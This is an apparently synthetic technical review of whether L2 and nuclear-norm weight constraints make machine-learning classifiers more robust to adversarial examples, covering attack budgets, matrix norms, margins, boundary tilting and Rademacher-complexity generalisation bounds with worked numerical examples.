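# L2-norm and nuclear-norm constraints and the adversarial robustness of learned models

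## What is being constrained, and what is it meant to protect against?

Some proposed defences in machine learning limit the size of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to prevent small, deliberate changes to an input from causing wrong answers. They rest on the claim that, among models that fit the data, those with smaller weights should be harder to fool. The defences differ mostly in how they measure size. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The nuclear norm depends on how a matrix of weights stretches its inputs, and constraining it favours matrices that stretch in only a few directions.

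The claim is about as old as the problem. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that neural networks classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, usually too faint to notice, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". They also trained three linear classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with penalties of 0.0001, 0.01 and 1 on the squared weights. The average change needed to bring accuracy to zero rose with the penalty, from 0.062 to 0.1 to 0.14 per pixel (root-mean-square, with pixel values from 0 to 1). Error on test images rose too, from 7.4% to 9.4% to 20%. The most heavily penalised model was the hardest to fool, but it also got a fifth of its training images wrong, whereas the claim is about models that fit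 the data.

### Fooling a classifier

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example relative to an original input that the classifier gets right. The adversarial example gets its highest score for a wrong class, is at most a distance epsilon from the original, and is still a legal input (for an image, every pixel value has to stay in range). The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, is a photograph of a panda that a network no longer recognises after a change that a person can't see.

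The meaning of epsilon, the attack budget, depends on how distance is measured. An L-infinity attack limits the largest change to any one coordinate, so the attacker may alter every pixel a little. An L2 attack limits the straight-line length of the whole change, the square root of the summed squares, so the attacker may concentrate the change in a few pixels. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, fixed the budgets that most researchers now use for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. These budgets allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and shifting each of them by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An L2 attacker, however, may change a single number by 0.5, nearly sixteen times the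 L-infinity limit.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model under L-infinity attack has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It was trained adversarially, meaning on inputs that an attack had altered to fool the current version of the model.

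Robustness has to hold against whatever the attacker does, and random noise is a very poor test of that. Szegedy and colleagues distorted MNIST digits with random noise until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

Three attacks come up often. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), finds the direction that raises the model's loss for each input coordinate, then shifts every coordinate by the full budget in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the input back inside the budget after each one. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks in sequence, including two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and counts an input as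 robust only if all four fail.

FGSM is the weakest of these attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it was designed for speed, and it does not try to find the smallest change that works. But any attack can miss changes that would fool the model. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, according to Croce and colleagues, so researchers attack the model and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which better attacks can lower but never raise.

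Croce and Hein show that a weak attack can badly overstate a model's robustness. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant changes no decisions, but the gradient that PGD follows can then round to zero, which stalls the attack. PGD was failing for this reason on one CIFAR-10 defence, and dividing the defence's scores by a constant made the PGD estimate much more accurate. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, the robust accuracy of 13 fell by more than 10%. Norm penalties need particular care because shrinking the weights changes the scale of the scores, which may look like a change in robustness if the attack is weak.

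### Sizing a matrix

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function. Any matrix scales its inputs by fixed factors along a set of perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and the number of nonzero ones is its rank. All the norms discussed here can be computed from the singular values.

A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 stretches an input of length 1 to length 3 along one direction, to length 4 along the other, and to something in between for any mixture of the two. The table compares it with a rank-one matrix with singular values 5 and 0.

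| Measure | How to compute it | Singular values 3, 4 | Singular values 5, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | the largest singular value | 4 | 5 |
| L2 (Frobenius) norm | square root of the sum of squared singular values | 5 | 5 |
| Nuclear norm | sum of the singular values | 7 | 5 |
| Effective rank | nuclear norm divided by Frobenius norm | 1.4 | 1 |

The Frobenius norm is also the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so computing it doesn't require the singular values. This is one reason the L2 penalty takes less compute than the nuclear-norm penalty.

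The L2 penalty is the same for both matrices in the table, but the nuclear-norm penalty is smaller for the second, which has rank one. This is why penalizing the nuclear norm favors low rank. However, the rank-one matrix also has the larger spectral norm (top row), so it can stretch an input further. At a fixed L2 norm, lowering the rank tends to increase this maximum stretch.

Effective rank in this sense comes from Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*. It is a smooth substitute for rank that doesn't depend on overall scale, because doubling every weight doubles both norms and leaves their ratio unchanged. Other papers use the same name for other quantities, so a reader comparing effective ranks between papers has to check the formula first. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight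 Decay*, compute effective rank from the entropy of the singular values' shares of their sum, which gives about 1.98 for the pair (3, 4). They reject stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm over the squared spectral norm, here 1.56) because it can be close to one while many directions are still active.

The norms always stand in the same order:

spectral norm ≤ Frobenius norm ≤ nuclear norm ≤ √rank × Frobenius norm

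For the pair (3, 4), the inequalities are 4 ≤ 5 ≤ 7 ≤ 7.07. The first holds because the square of the largest singular value is only one of the terms under the square root. The second holds because squaring the sum of the singular values gives all their squares plus some products that cannot be negative (49 is 25 plus 24). The third applies a standard fact about vectors, stated by Langenberg and colleagues, to the list of singular values. If a vector has only s nonzero entries, the sum of their absolute values is at most √s times the vector's L2 length. For the list of singular values, s is the rank.

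The chain implies that a cap on the nuclear norm also caps the L2 (Frobenius) norm and the spectral norm at the same number. A cap on the L2 norm caps the spectral norm at the same number too, but it caps the nuclear norm only up to a factor of √rank, which is about 32 for a matrix of rank 1,000. These bounds on the spectral norm can be very loose. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix leaves every input unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1, but its L2 norm is about 32 and its nuclear norm is 1,000.

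### Penalties and hard limits

Training can keep a norm small with a penalty or a hard limit. A penalty adds the norm (or its square), multiplied by a chosen strength, to the training loss. A hard limit forbids weights whose norm exceeds a set value. Langenberg and colleagues use penalties, adding the nuclear norm of each layer's matrix to the ordinary loss with a separate strength per layer. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) tests, among other methods, a hard limit called singular value clipping. It moves a layer back to the set of layers whose largest singular value is below a bound.

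Weight decay, the most common penalty, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Under plain gradient descent this is the same as an L2 penalty, because the gradient of half the squared L2 norm is the weights themselves. Andriianov and colleagues recall that the equivalence breaks under optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient for each weight separately, and that this is why the popular AdamW applies the decay as a separate step. They also cite an older result that connects the L2 and nuclear norms. If a matrix is written as a product of two factors, with an L2 penalty on each, choosing the factors that minimise the total penalty gives a nuclear-norm penalty on the product. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 4, the minimum is reached when each factor has singular values √3 and 2. Each factor then has a squared L2 norm of 3 + 4 = 7, and half the sum over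 the two factors is 7, the nuclear norm of the original matrix. Ordinary weight decay on two matrices that a network multiplies together therefore, in effect, pushes their product towards low rank.

In a convex problem, where the loss has no separate valleys, penalizing the norm is equivalent to setting a hard limit on it. The lowest achievable loss falls as the limit loosens, and convexity means that a graph of this loss against the limit never bulges upwards. A straight line can therefore touch the curve from below at any point, and its steepness is the penalty strength that selects the same model as the limit at that point. So each penalty strength matches some limit, and each limit that binds matches some penalty strength.

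The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the curve of lowest achievable loss against norm may not be convex either. Suppose there are only three models to choose from, with norms 0, 1 and 2 and losses 1, 0.9 and 0. Limiting the norm to 1 selects the middle model. No penalty proportional to the norm can select it, because the penalty's strength would have to be below 0.1 for the middle model to beat the first and above 0.9 for it to beat the last. Szegedy and colleagues met the same problem when searching for adversarial examples. They replaced the hard requirement that the label must change with a penalty, and noted that this is exact only for convex losses.

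In practice, training a network usually ends in a local minimum, so a penalised network that ends up with a norm of 10 may not be the best network with a norm of 10 or less. A penalty also doesn't guarantee a specific bound in advance, which some theorems require. Those in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2020) assume that the spectral norm of each layer stays below a fixed bound, so someone who trains with a penalty has to measure the norms afterwards to apply them.

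### What "L2" refers to

Papers use "L2" for at least three things. In "L2 penalty", it refers to the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of the weights. Liang and Huang use "ℓ2 norm" for a layer's largest singular value, also called the spectral norm. In "L2 attack", it refers to the length of the attacker's change to the input, which is not a property of the model. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has an L2 norm of 5 in the first usage and 4 in the second. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change this matrix's output by at most 4 × 0.5 = 2, because the spectral norm determines the largest output change possible for a given budget. Yang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by giving the spectral norm its own symbol and using the L2 sign only for inputs and attacks.

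The confusion probably persists because it is harmless in the simplest case, a linear model with a single output. Such a model has one row of weights, and a matrix with one row has at most one nonzero singular value, so its spectral, Frobenius and nuclear norms are equal. Weight size and attack damage are also most tightly linked in this setting. For linear regression, *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) bounds the extra error under attack above and below by expressions in the squared L2 norm of the parameters. When a layer has many outputs, the norms can differ, and an argument about one no longer automatically applies to the others.

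### Complexity and size

Defenders of norm constraints often call them complexity control. Yang and colleagues do so when they recommend low-rank constraints on a classifier's weights to make it less open to attack. "Complexity" here means how rich the set of functions available to training is. The usual measure is Rademacher complexity, roughly how well the best function in the set can match labels assigned by coin flip. If the set can match any coin flips, a good fit on the training data is no assurance of a good fit on new data (generalisation bounds make this precise).

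A cap on the norm does not reduce the number of parameters. A network with a billion weights and a very tight cap can compute only functions that barely respond to their input, while a much smaller network with no cap may be able to compute some very jagged ones. *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) shows that capping the norms puts a common limit on how fast the output of any function the network can compute changes, though that limit may be large. It also notes that without a cap, neural networks can fit any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, and the Rademacher complexity goes to its maximum of about 1.

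*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that networks need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. Capacity here means the size of the network, so the finding is compatible with the claim that norm constraints improve robustness, because a large network can have small weights. The paper's explanation is harder to reconcile with that claim. It argues that a boundary that keeps a safe distance from every data point can be far more complicated than one that only separates the classes. If so, a tight enough cap on the weights could rule out the functions that resist attack.

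## Why should small weights make a linear model harder to fool?

A linear model's boundary is always flat, so the difficulty about complicated boundaries does not arise. With two classes, the model multiplies each coordinate of an input x by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and chooses a class by the sign of the total. This total is the input's score, w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. For such a model, a theorem with a short proof links weight size to robustness.

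### The worst possible change

An attacker who adds a change δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, whatever the input. If the model correctly classifies an input as positive, the attacker wants w·δ to be as negative as the limit on the size of δ allows.

With an L2 budget of epsilon, the attacker does best by moving the input a distance epsilon directly against w, which lowers the score by epsilon times the L2 norm of w. With an L-infinity budget of epsilon, the attacker can shift each coordinate by epsilon against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by epsilon times the L1 norm of w, which is the sum of the absolute weights.

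With weights w = (3, 4) and a budget of 0.1, the worst L2 change to the input is (−0.06, −0.08), which lowers the score by 0.5. The worst L-infinity change is (−0.1, −0.1), which lowers it by 0.7. FGSM makes this second change, so it is the best possible L-infinity attack on a linear model, although it is a weak attack on deep networks.

The same reasoning works for any norm. The dual norm of w is the most that a change of length 1 in the original norm can move the score. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is L1. Langenberg and colleagues associate robustness to attacks bounded in a given norm with a small dual norm of the weights.

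### Why shrinking the weights is not enough

Halving the weights w and bias b halves every score and changes no prediction. It also halves how far an attacker can move the score, so the same attacks still succeed. Robustness therefore depends on the size of the score divided by a norm of w. For L2 attacks, the divisor is the L2 norm, and the ratio is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, called the geometric margin. For L-infinity attacks, the divisor is the L1 norm.

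A penalty on the weights helps only because the training loss sets a scale for the scores. The hinge loss, which support vector machines (SVMs) use, is zero when an input scores at least 1 on the correct side and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. If every training point scores at least 1, each lies at least 1 divided by the L2 norm of w from the boundary. So among the classifiers that give every training point such a score, the one with the smallest L2 norm has the largest geometric margin. *Robust SVM Optimization in Banach spaces* (2022) restates this problem geometrically, as finding the closest points of the two classes' convex hulls (the smallest convex regions that contain each class). The boundary with the largest margin cuts the line between those two points in half at a right angle.

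The logistic loss keeps falling as the scores grow but never reaches zero. On separable data (data that some linear classifier gets entirely right), training can therefore always lower the loss by scaling up w, which adds no robustness. An L2 penalty penalizes this scaling. The way to get high scores with the smallest penalty is then to turn w towards a direction in which the training points lie far from the boundary.

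A simple training set has two points, (1, 0) in the positive class and (−1, 0) in the negative class. Two classifiers with b = 0 both separate them. The upright classifier has w = (1, 0) and the tilted classifier has w = (1, 10). Both give the points scores of 1 and −1, so they have the same hinge loss and the same logistic loss. But the points lie 1 unit from the upright boundary and only about 0.1 from the tilted one. Moving the positive point to (0.99, −0.10) fools the tilted classifier. The squared norms are 1 and 101, so with any L2 penalty, however weak, the upright classifier has the lower total loss.

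The second coordinate is zero in both training points, so a weight on it changes no training score. But an attacker can easily exploit that weight by changing the coordinate. An L2 penalty removes the weight, along with any other part of w that is perpendicular to all the training inputs.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples in general arise in much this way. Real data fill only a thin part of the input space, and a boundary can separate the classes well there yet tilt so far that it runs close to the data. Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the angle between w and the line that joins the two class means. An angle of zero gives the classifier that assigns each input to the nearer mean, which they treat as the least vulnerable. For the tilted classifier above, the angle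 is about 84 degrees out of a possible 90.

The data can vary slightly along the direction of the lean. Tanay and Griffin work out a case with normally distributed data, where the variance is 1 along one direction and one millionth along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the points, so accuracy on clean data would barely change.

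They then trained SVMs to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, using seven strengths of L2 penalty. The angle between w and the line between the means was about 4 degrees under the strongest penalty and about 83 degrees under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. With weaker penalties, training error approached zero, test error rose, and w tilted further toward directions in which the digits hardly vary. Strengthening a very weak penalty therefore improved both clean accuracy and robustness at first, but further gains in robustness eventually came with lower accuracy.

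When the penalty is strong enough that every training point scores below 1, the hinge loss is linear in w, and each point pulls w towards its own class with equal force. If the classes have equal size, the sum of these pulls points along the difference between the class means.

Another of their experiments is less favourable to the idea that small weights are enough. They made two classes of images that differ only in whether the right half is black or white, then replaced 5% of the images with random pixels. An SVM with a suitable penalty misclassified some of the corrupted images and had a tilt of about 3 degrees. A hard-margin SVM, which has to classify every training image correctly, had a tilt of about 87 degrees and was very easy to fool. Yet by construction the hard-margin SVM has the smallest weights of any linear classifier that gives every training image a score of at least 1 on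 the correct side. Even the smallest weights that could fit the corrupted images were large in low-variance directions. The average margin was tiny, even though the hard-margin SVM makes the margin of the closest image as big as possible.

The penalty also depends on the coordinates in which the model receives its input, and it protects against small changes in the pixels only if it applies to weights on the pixels. Before training, practitioners often rescale the data so that every direction has the same variance. If a direction has a standard deviation of 0.001, this stretches it a thousandfold, and a weight of 1 on the stretched coordinate acts like a weight of 1,000 on the original. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits in this way (PCA whitening) and chose the penalty that gave the best accuracy. Test error was only 1.5%, but the tilt was 90 degrees to two decimal places, and changes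 of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change the class. Rounding errors contributed to this by leaving traces of variance in directions that should have had none, but normalising each pixel instead still produced a tilt of about 86 degrees.

Tanay and Griffin suspected that adversarial examples in deep networks come from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting, though they did not know how to regularise a network against it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions.

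### An L2 penalty against an L-infinity attack

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If all 784 weights equal 1/28, the weight vector has an L2 norm of 1 and an L1 norm of 28. If one weight equals 1 and the rest are zero, both norms are 1. The L2 penalty is the same in both cases, but an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.1 can lower the score by 2.8 in the first case and by only 0.1 in the second.

Langenberg and colleagues call the ratio of the weights' L1 norm to their L2 norm "effective sparsity". It lies between 1 and √n for n inputs. The worst damage from an L-infinity attack is the attack budget times the effective sparsity times the L2 norm, and an L2 penalty acts directly on only the L2 norm.

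An L2 penalty can even make a linear model easier to fool. Suppose one input coordinate is 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative, and a hundred others are each 0.2 for the positive class and −0.2 for the negative. The smallest L2 weights that give every point a score of 1 on the correct side are 0.2 on the strong coordinate and 0.04 on each weak one. Using the strong coordinate alone requires a weight of 1.

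| Weights | L2 distance to boundary | L-infinity distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 norm (all coordinates) | 2.24 | 0.24 |
| Smallest L1 norm (strong coordinate only) | 1 | 1 |

The L2 penalty spreads the weight over many weak coordinates, which more than doubles the L2 distance to the decision boundary but cuts the L-infinity distance by about three quarters. An L1 penalty would put the weight on the strong coordinate instead. The right penalty for defending a linear model against a known attack is therefore the dual of the attacker's norm.

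Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to argue that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. With n weights of average size m, an L-infinity attack moves the score by epsilon × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs. Tanay and Griffin object that the clean score also grows with n if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. To test this, they enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and measured the change needed to fool an SVM on 99% of test images. The L2 length of the change rose from 4.6 to 31, but the change per pixel stayed at about 0.16. The objection seems right for enlarged images, where the extra pixels repeat the old signal. It is less convincing when extra inputs carry little signal but still receive weight, as the weak coordinates do in the table.

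### When a penalty is the same thing as robust training

The results so far concern a model after training. Other work examines whether training with a penalty is equivalent to training against an attacker, and for least squares it is. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) restates the result that if an adversary may alter the whole table of training inputs by a matrix with Frobenius norm at most γ, the worst-case error (the L2 norm of the residuals) is the ordinary error plus γ times the L2 norm of the weights.

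For classification, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved a similar equivalence. Suppose an adversary may move the training inputs, provided that the lengths of all the moves add up to at most c. Then, for any linear classifier,

worst-case total hinge loss = ordinary total hinge loss + c × norm of w

where the norm of w is the dual of the norm that measures the moves. Minimising one side is the same as minimising the other, so a norm-penalised SVM is already a robust one.

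If the classifier gets some training point wrong, that point is on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so the adversary can use the whole budget there and raise the loss by c times the norm of w. Splitting the budget between points can't do better, because moving a point never raises its loss by more than the distance moved times the norm of w.

The theorem has several conditions, and they matter for how far it supports norm penalties as a defence:

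- No linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. Otherwise the adversary may waste some of the budget on points that score well above 1, and the right-hand side is only an upper bound. With more input coordinates than training points, the data are usually separable, so the exact equivalence fails for the heavily overparameterised models that worry people most.
- The budget c covers the whole training set. The attacks used to measure robust accuracy give every input its own budget. With 10,000 training points, a shared budget of 1 averages out to 0.0001 per point.
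- The loss is the hinge loss, and the norm in the penalty is not squared. The square matters little in practice, since Xu and colleagues note that the usual squared penalty gives an equivalent problem at a different strength.

If each input has its own budget epsilon, the exact worst case has the term epsilon × norm of w inside each point's hinge loss, so a point far enough from the boundary contributes nothing. Adding epsilon times the norm to the average loss still gives an upper bound, whether or not the data are separable, but it also penalises points that the attacker could never push over the boundary. Xu and colleagues consider per-input budgets too pessimistic for ordinary noise, which is unlikely to hit every input in the worst way at once. They mainly use their theorem to explain why regularised SVMs do well on new data. But a deliberate attacker can choose the worst change for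 each input, so the per-input version is the relevant one for security.

### Accurate but fragile

The hard-margin SVM showed that the smallest weights that fit noisy data can still be large. Hao and Zhang work this out for linear regression in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*. Their clean risk is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the true function. For the adversarial risk, an attacker first moves the input by an L2 distance of up to α. The worst move always adds α times the L2 norm of the learned weights to the size of the gap, and squaring the new gap gives

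clean risk + α² × squared norm ≤ adversarial risk ≤ 2 × (clean risk + α² × squared norm)

where the squared norm is an average over training sets. A model can therefore have almost no clean risk and a huge adversarial risk, if its weights are large in directions that hardly affect ordinary predictions.

In benign overfitting, a model with more parameters than data points fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts well. Hao and Zhang study the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm. They prove that, under the usual conditions for benign overfitting and unless the noise is very small, this fit's clean risk goes to zero as the amount of data grows, while its adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed perturbation budget.

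A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 training points, label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a million low-variance directions, each with a variance of one millionth. Each training input then has a component of length about 1 in these directions, and the components of different inputs are nearly perpendicular. To reproduce the noise in one label, the model adds about 0.1 times that input's component to its weights. Because these additions are nearly perpendicular, all 10,000 sum to a vector of length about 10. A new input is almost perpendicular to this vector, so its prediction changes by only about 0.01, for a squared error of 0.0001. But an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move the input along the vector and shift the prediction by 1. This makes the squared error about ten thousand times larger, the same boundary tilting effect in a regression problem.

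Ridge regression adds λ times the squared L2 norm to the average squared error, which stops the model from fitting the noise exactly. In the example, λ = 0.0001 halves the length of the noise vector, and λ = 0.0009 reduces it to a tenth, which cuts the attacker's contribution to the squared error from 1 to 0.01. If the true signal lies in a few directions with a variance of about 1, a penalty this small makes the model more robust while hardly affecting its fit to the signal.

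Hao and Zhang also prove that if the variances and the true weights both decrease slowly from one direction to the next, no value of λ can both keep the adversarial risk bounded and keep the clean risk within a fixed multiple of the unpenalised model's. In their abstract, they say that the two risks cannot both be small. This is stronger than the theorem, because a clean risk many times larger than the unpenalised model's may still go to zero.

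Hao and Zhang attribute the unlimited growth of adversarial risk in overfitted linear models to noise. Without noise, the smallest-norm exact fit is a projection of the true weights, so its norm cannot exceed theirs. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, cite a result by Donhauser and colleagues that seems to contradict this, in which overfitted linear models were vulnerable even without noise. The disagreement is partly about what counts as vulnerable. Donhauser and colleagues found that the unpenalised fit had a higher adversarial risk than penalised ones, whereas Hao and Zhang study a risk that grows without limit. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* shows that adversarially trained linear classifiers can also overfit benignly, which Hao and Zhang reconcile with their theorem by pointing to the low noise in that setting.

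Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, object that such results depend heavily on the data distribution and the linear model, and do not show whether some other exact fit would be robust. They show that for a broad class of smooth functions with noisy labels, every exact fit is vulnerable, including the one with the smallest norm. An exact fit reproduces the noise at every training point, so an attacker can move a new input to whichever training point within reach has the noisiest label. More data can make this worse, because more training points come within reach.

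## Does a simpler model stay robust on data it has not seen?

The margin argument covers the inputs a model trained on, and robustness on those inputs often does not carry over to new ones. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a network trained against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that reached about 96% robust accuracy on its training images but only 47% on test images. A second argument for norm constraints is that they narrow this gap, because a smaller set of possible models has fewer ways to fit the training data by luck.

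### Fitting coin flips

The Rademacher complexity of a set of functions measures how well the set can match random signs on n training inputs. Each input gets a sign of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each function's score on an input is multiplied by that input's sign, and the products are averaged over the n inputs. The complexity is the highest average that any function in the set achieves, averaged over all possible assignments of signs. It is 0 for a set with a single function, and 1 for a set of functions with scores between −1 and 1 that can match every assignment exactly.

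For linear models w·x with an L2 norm of at most B, the calculation is short. The best w for a given toss has length B and points along the sum of the signed inputs. Those inputs mostly cancel, so if each has length at most R, their sum has an average length of at most R√n. Dividing by n gives

Rademacher complexity ≤ B × R / √n

The number of coordinates doesn't appear. Halving the cap on the weights halves the bound, and so does collecting four times as much data.

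A standard theorem turns this into a statement about new data. For a chosen margin γ, with high probability and for every model in the set at once,

error on new data ≤ share of training inputs that score below γ on the correct side + 2BR/(γ√n) + a small term for unlucky sampling

With 60,000 images of length at most 10, B = 1 and γ = 1, the middle term is about 0.08, and at 99% confidence the last term is 0.02. Error on new images is then at most about ten percentage points above the share of training images that score below 1. Doubling both the weights and γ leaves the bound unchanged, so here too the norm matters only relative to the margin.

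### What an attacker adds

Yin and colleagues apply the same theorem to the worst score an attacker can cause. An L-infinity attack on a linear model lowers the score on the correct side by epsilon times the L1 norm of w. This shift is the same for every input, so it can match the coin tosses only as far as the numbers of heads and tails differ, typically by about √n in n tosses. Averaged over the n tosses, the attack therefore increases the models' match with the coins by at most epsilon/√n times the largest L1 norm that the cap allows.

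For inputs with d coordinates, an L2 cap of B allows an L1 norm of up to B√d, so the extra term grows with dimension. An L1 cap of B removes the factor of √d. The table uses epsilon = 0.1, B = 1 and 60,000 training inputs.

| Input | Coordinates | Extra term, L2 cap | Extra term, L1 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.023 | 0.0004 |
| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 0.158 | 0.0004 |

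Yin and colleagues also prove that the complexity under attack is at least as large as both the clean complexity and a fixed fraction of the extra term, so a better proof can't remove the growth with dimension. But high complexity only means that some model in the set has a large gap, and training may well pick a different one.

The table makes the L1 cap look better than it is, because an L1 cap of 1 permits far fewer models than an L2 cap of 1. If the task needs equal weights on all 784 pixels of a digit, the L1 cap has to rise to 28 to permit the same model as an L2 cap of 1, and the two extra terms become equal. The L1 cap has a real advantage when a few coordinates carry most of the signal.

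Against an L2 attack, the same steps under an L2 cap give an extra term of epsilon × B/√n, which does not grow with dimension. For images with an L2 norm of 10, an epsilon of 0.5 raises the clean bound by only 5%. The L2 penalty suits the L2 attack here, as it did for margins.

Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on random samples of 1,000 MNIST digits to resist L-infinity attacks. A stronger L1 penalty narrowed the gap between robust training error and robust test error, and it did the same for a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST. A narrower gap doesn't imply higher robust accuracy, because a penalty strong enough to set every weight to zero closes the gap but leaves a useless classifier. The experiments did not test an L2 penalty.

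To test the effect of dimension, they resized the digits to 196 and 3,136 pixels while keeping each image's L2 length the same. The gap grew with the number of pixels. But fixing the length halves the brightness of each pixel in the enlarged digits, so the same epsilon is twice as large relative to the signal. At ordinary brightness, an image's length also grows with √d, and the clean term grows as fast as the extra one. Tanay and Griffin make much the same objection to the claim that high dimension alone causes adversarial examples.

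### Bounds for networks

For networks, Yin and colleagues cap the product of the layers' spectral norms at r. They prove that when all inputs have length R, the complexity under L-infinity attack is at least a constant times r × (R + epsilon × √d)/√n. This bound has the same form as the linear result, with r in place of B.

Upper bounds took longer because the usual proofs hold the inputs fixed, but an attacker's altered inputs change with the weights. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives what it describes as the first bound for deep networks, with a cap on each layer's Frobenius norm. Xiao and Sun (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, prove bounds that match the best known ones for clean data. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) extends the approach to networks whose layers carry out the steps of an optimisation algorithm.

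*S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, uses a bound that contains both the size and the rank of the weights. For a ReLU network (one that sets negative values to zero between layers) with l layers of h units, the gap is at most of the order of

(R + epsilon)/γ × √(l² × h × ln(lh) × P × S / n)

plus a small sampling term. P is the product of the squared spectral norms, and S is the sum of the layers' stable ranks (squared Frobenius norm over squared spectral norm). If the spectral norms stay fixed, lowering the rank reduces S and tightens the bound. This is a theoretical reason to expect low-rank weights to help on new data.

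This reason no longer holds if the L2 norm stays fixed instead. Two layers, each with singular values 3 and 4, give P × S = 800. Two rank-one layers, each with singular value 5, have the same L2 norms but give 1,250, because the effect of their larger spectral norms outweighs the effect of their lower rank.

The bound is also far too loose to guarantee anything for a realistic network. Suppose a network has ten layers of 1,000 units, with every spectral norm equal to 1 and every stable rank equal to 10. With 50,000 training inputs of length 1, a margin of 1 and a tiny attack budget, the formula bounds the error rate at about 43, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1 would take some 90 million inputs. Doubling each spectral norm would multiply the bound by about 1,000. These figures are rough because the formula omits a constant, but no plausible constant would bring the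 bound below 1.

Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance over a batch of inputs. According to *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026), it can make a network's Lipschitz constant (the most the output can change per unit change of input) grow exponentially with depth, even if each layer's norm is under control.

A loose bound may still rank models correctly. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* reports experiments in which networks with larger weight norms tended to have larger robust generalisation gaps. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the norm causes the gap, since longer training, for instance, might increase both.

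### One norm for complexity and sensitivity

In kernel methods, the two arguments for norm constraints come together. A kernel method maps each input to a list of features, possibly an infinite one, and fits a linear model to the features. The norm of the resulting function is the L2 norm of its weights in the feature space. If the map never increases the distance between two inputs, then

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ norm of f × L2 distance between x and x′

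so the Lipschitz constant can't exceed the norm. The norm also takes the place of B in the Rademacher bound. Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, combine the two facts:

error under L2 attack ≤ share of training inputs that score below γ + 2 × epsilon × norm of f + a term of order (norm of f)/(γ√n)

Only the first term on the right depends on the training scores, and its threshold is γ + 2 × epsilon × norm of f. If the norm is 5, epsilon is 0.1 and γ is 0.5, a training input must score at least 1.5 to count as safe. With 50,000 inputs whose feature lists have length 1, the last term is about 0.045, ignoring constants and logarithms.

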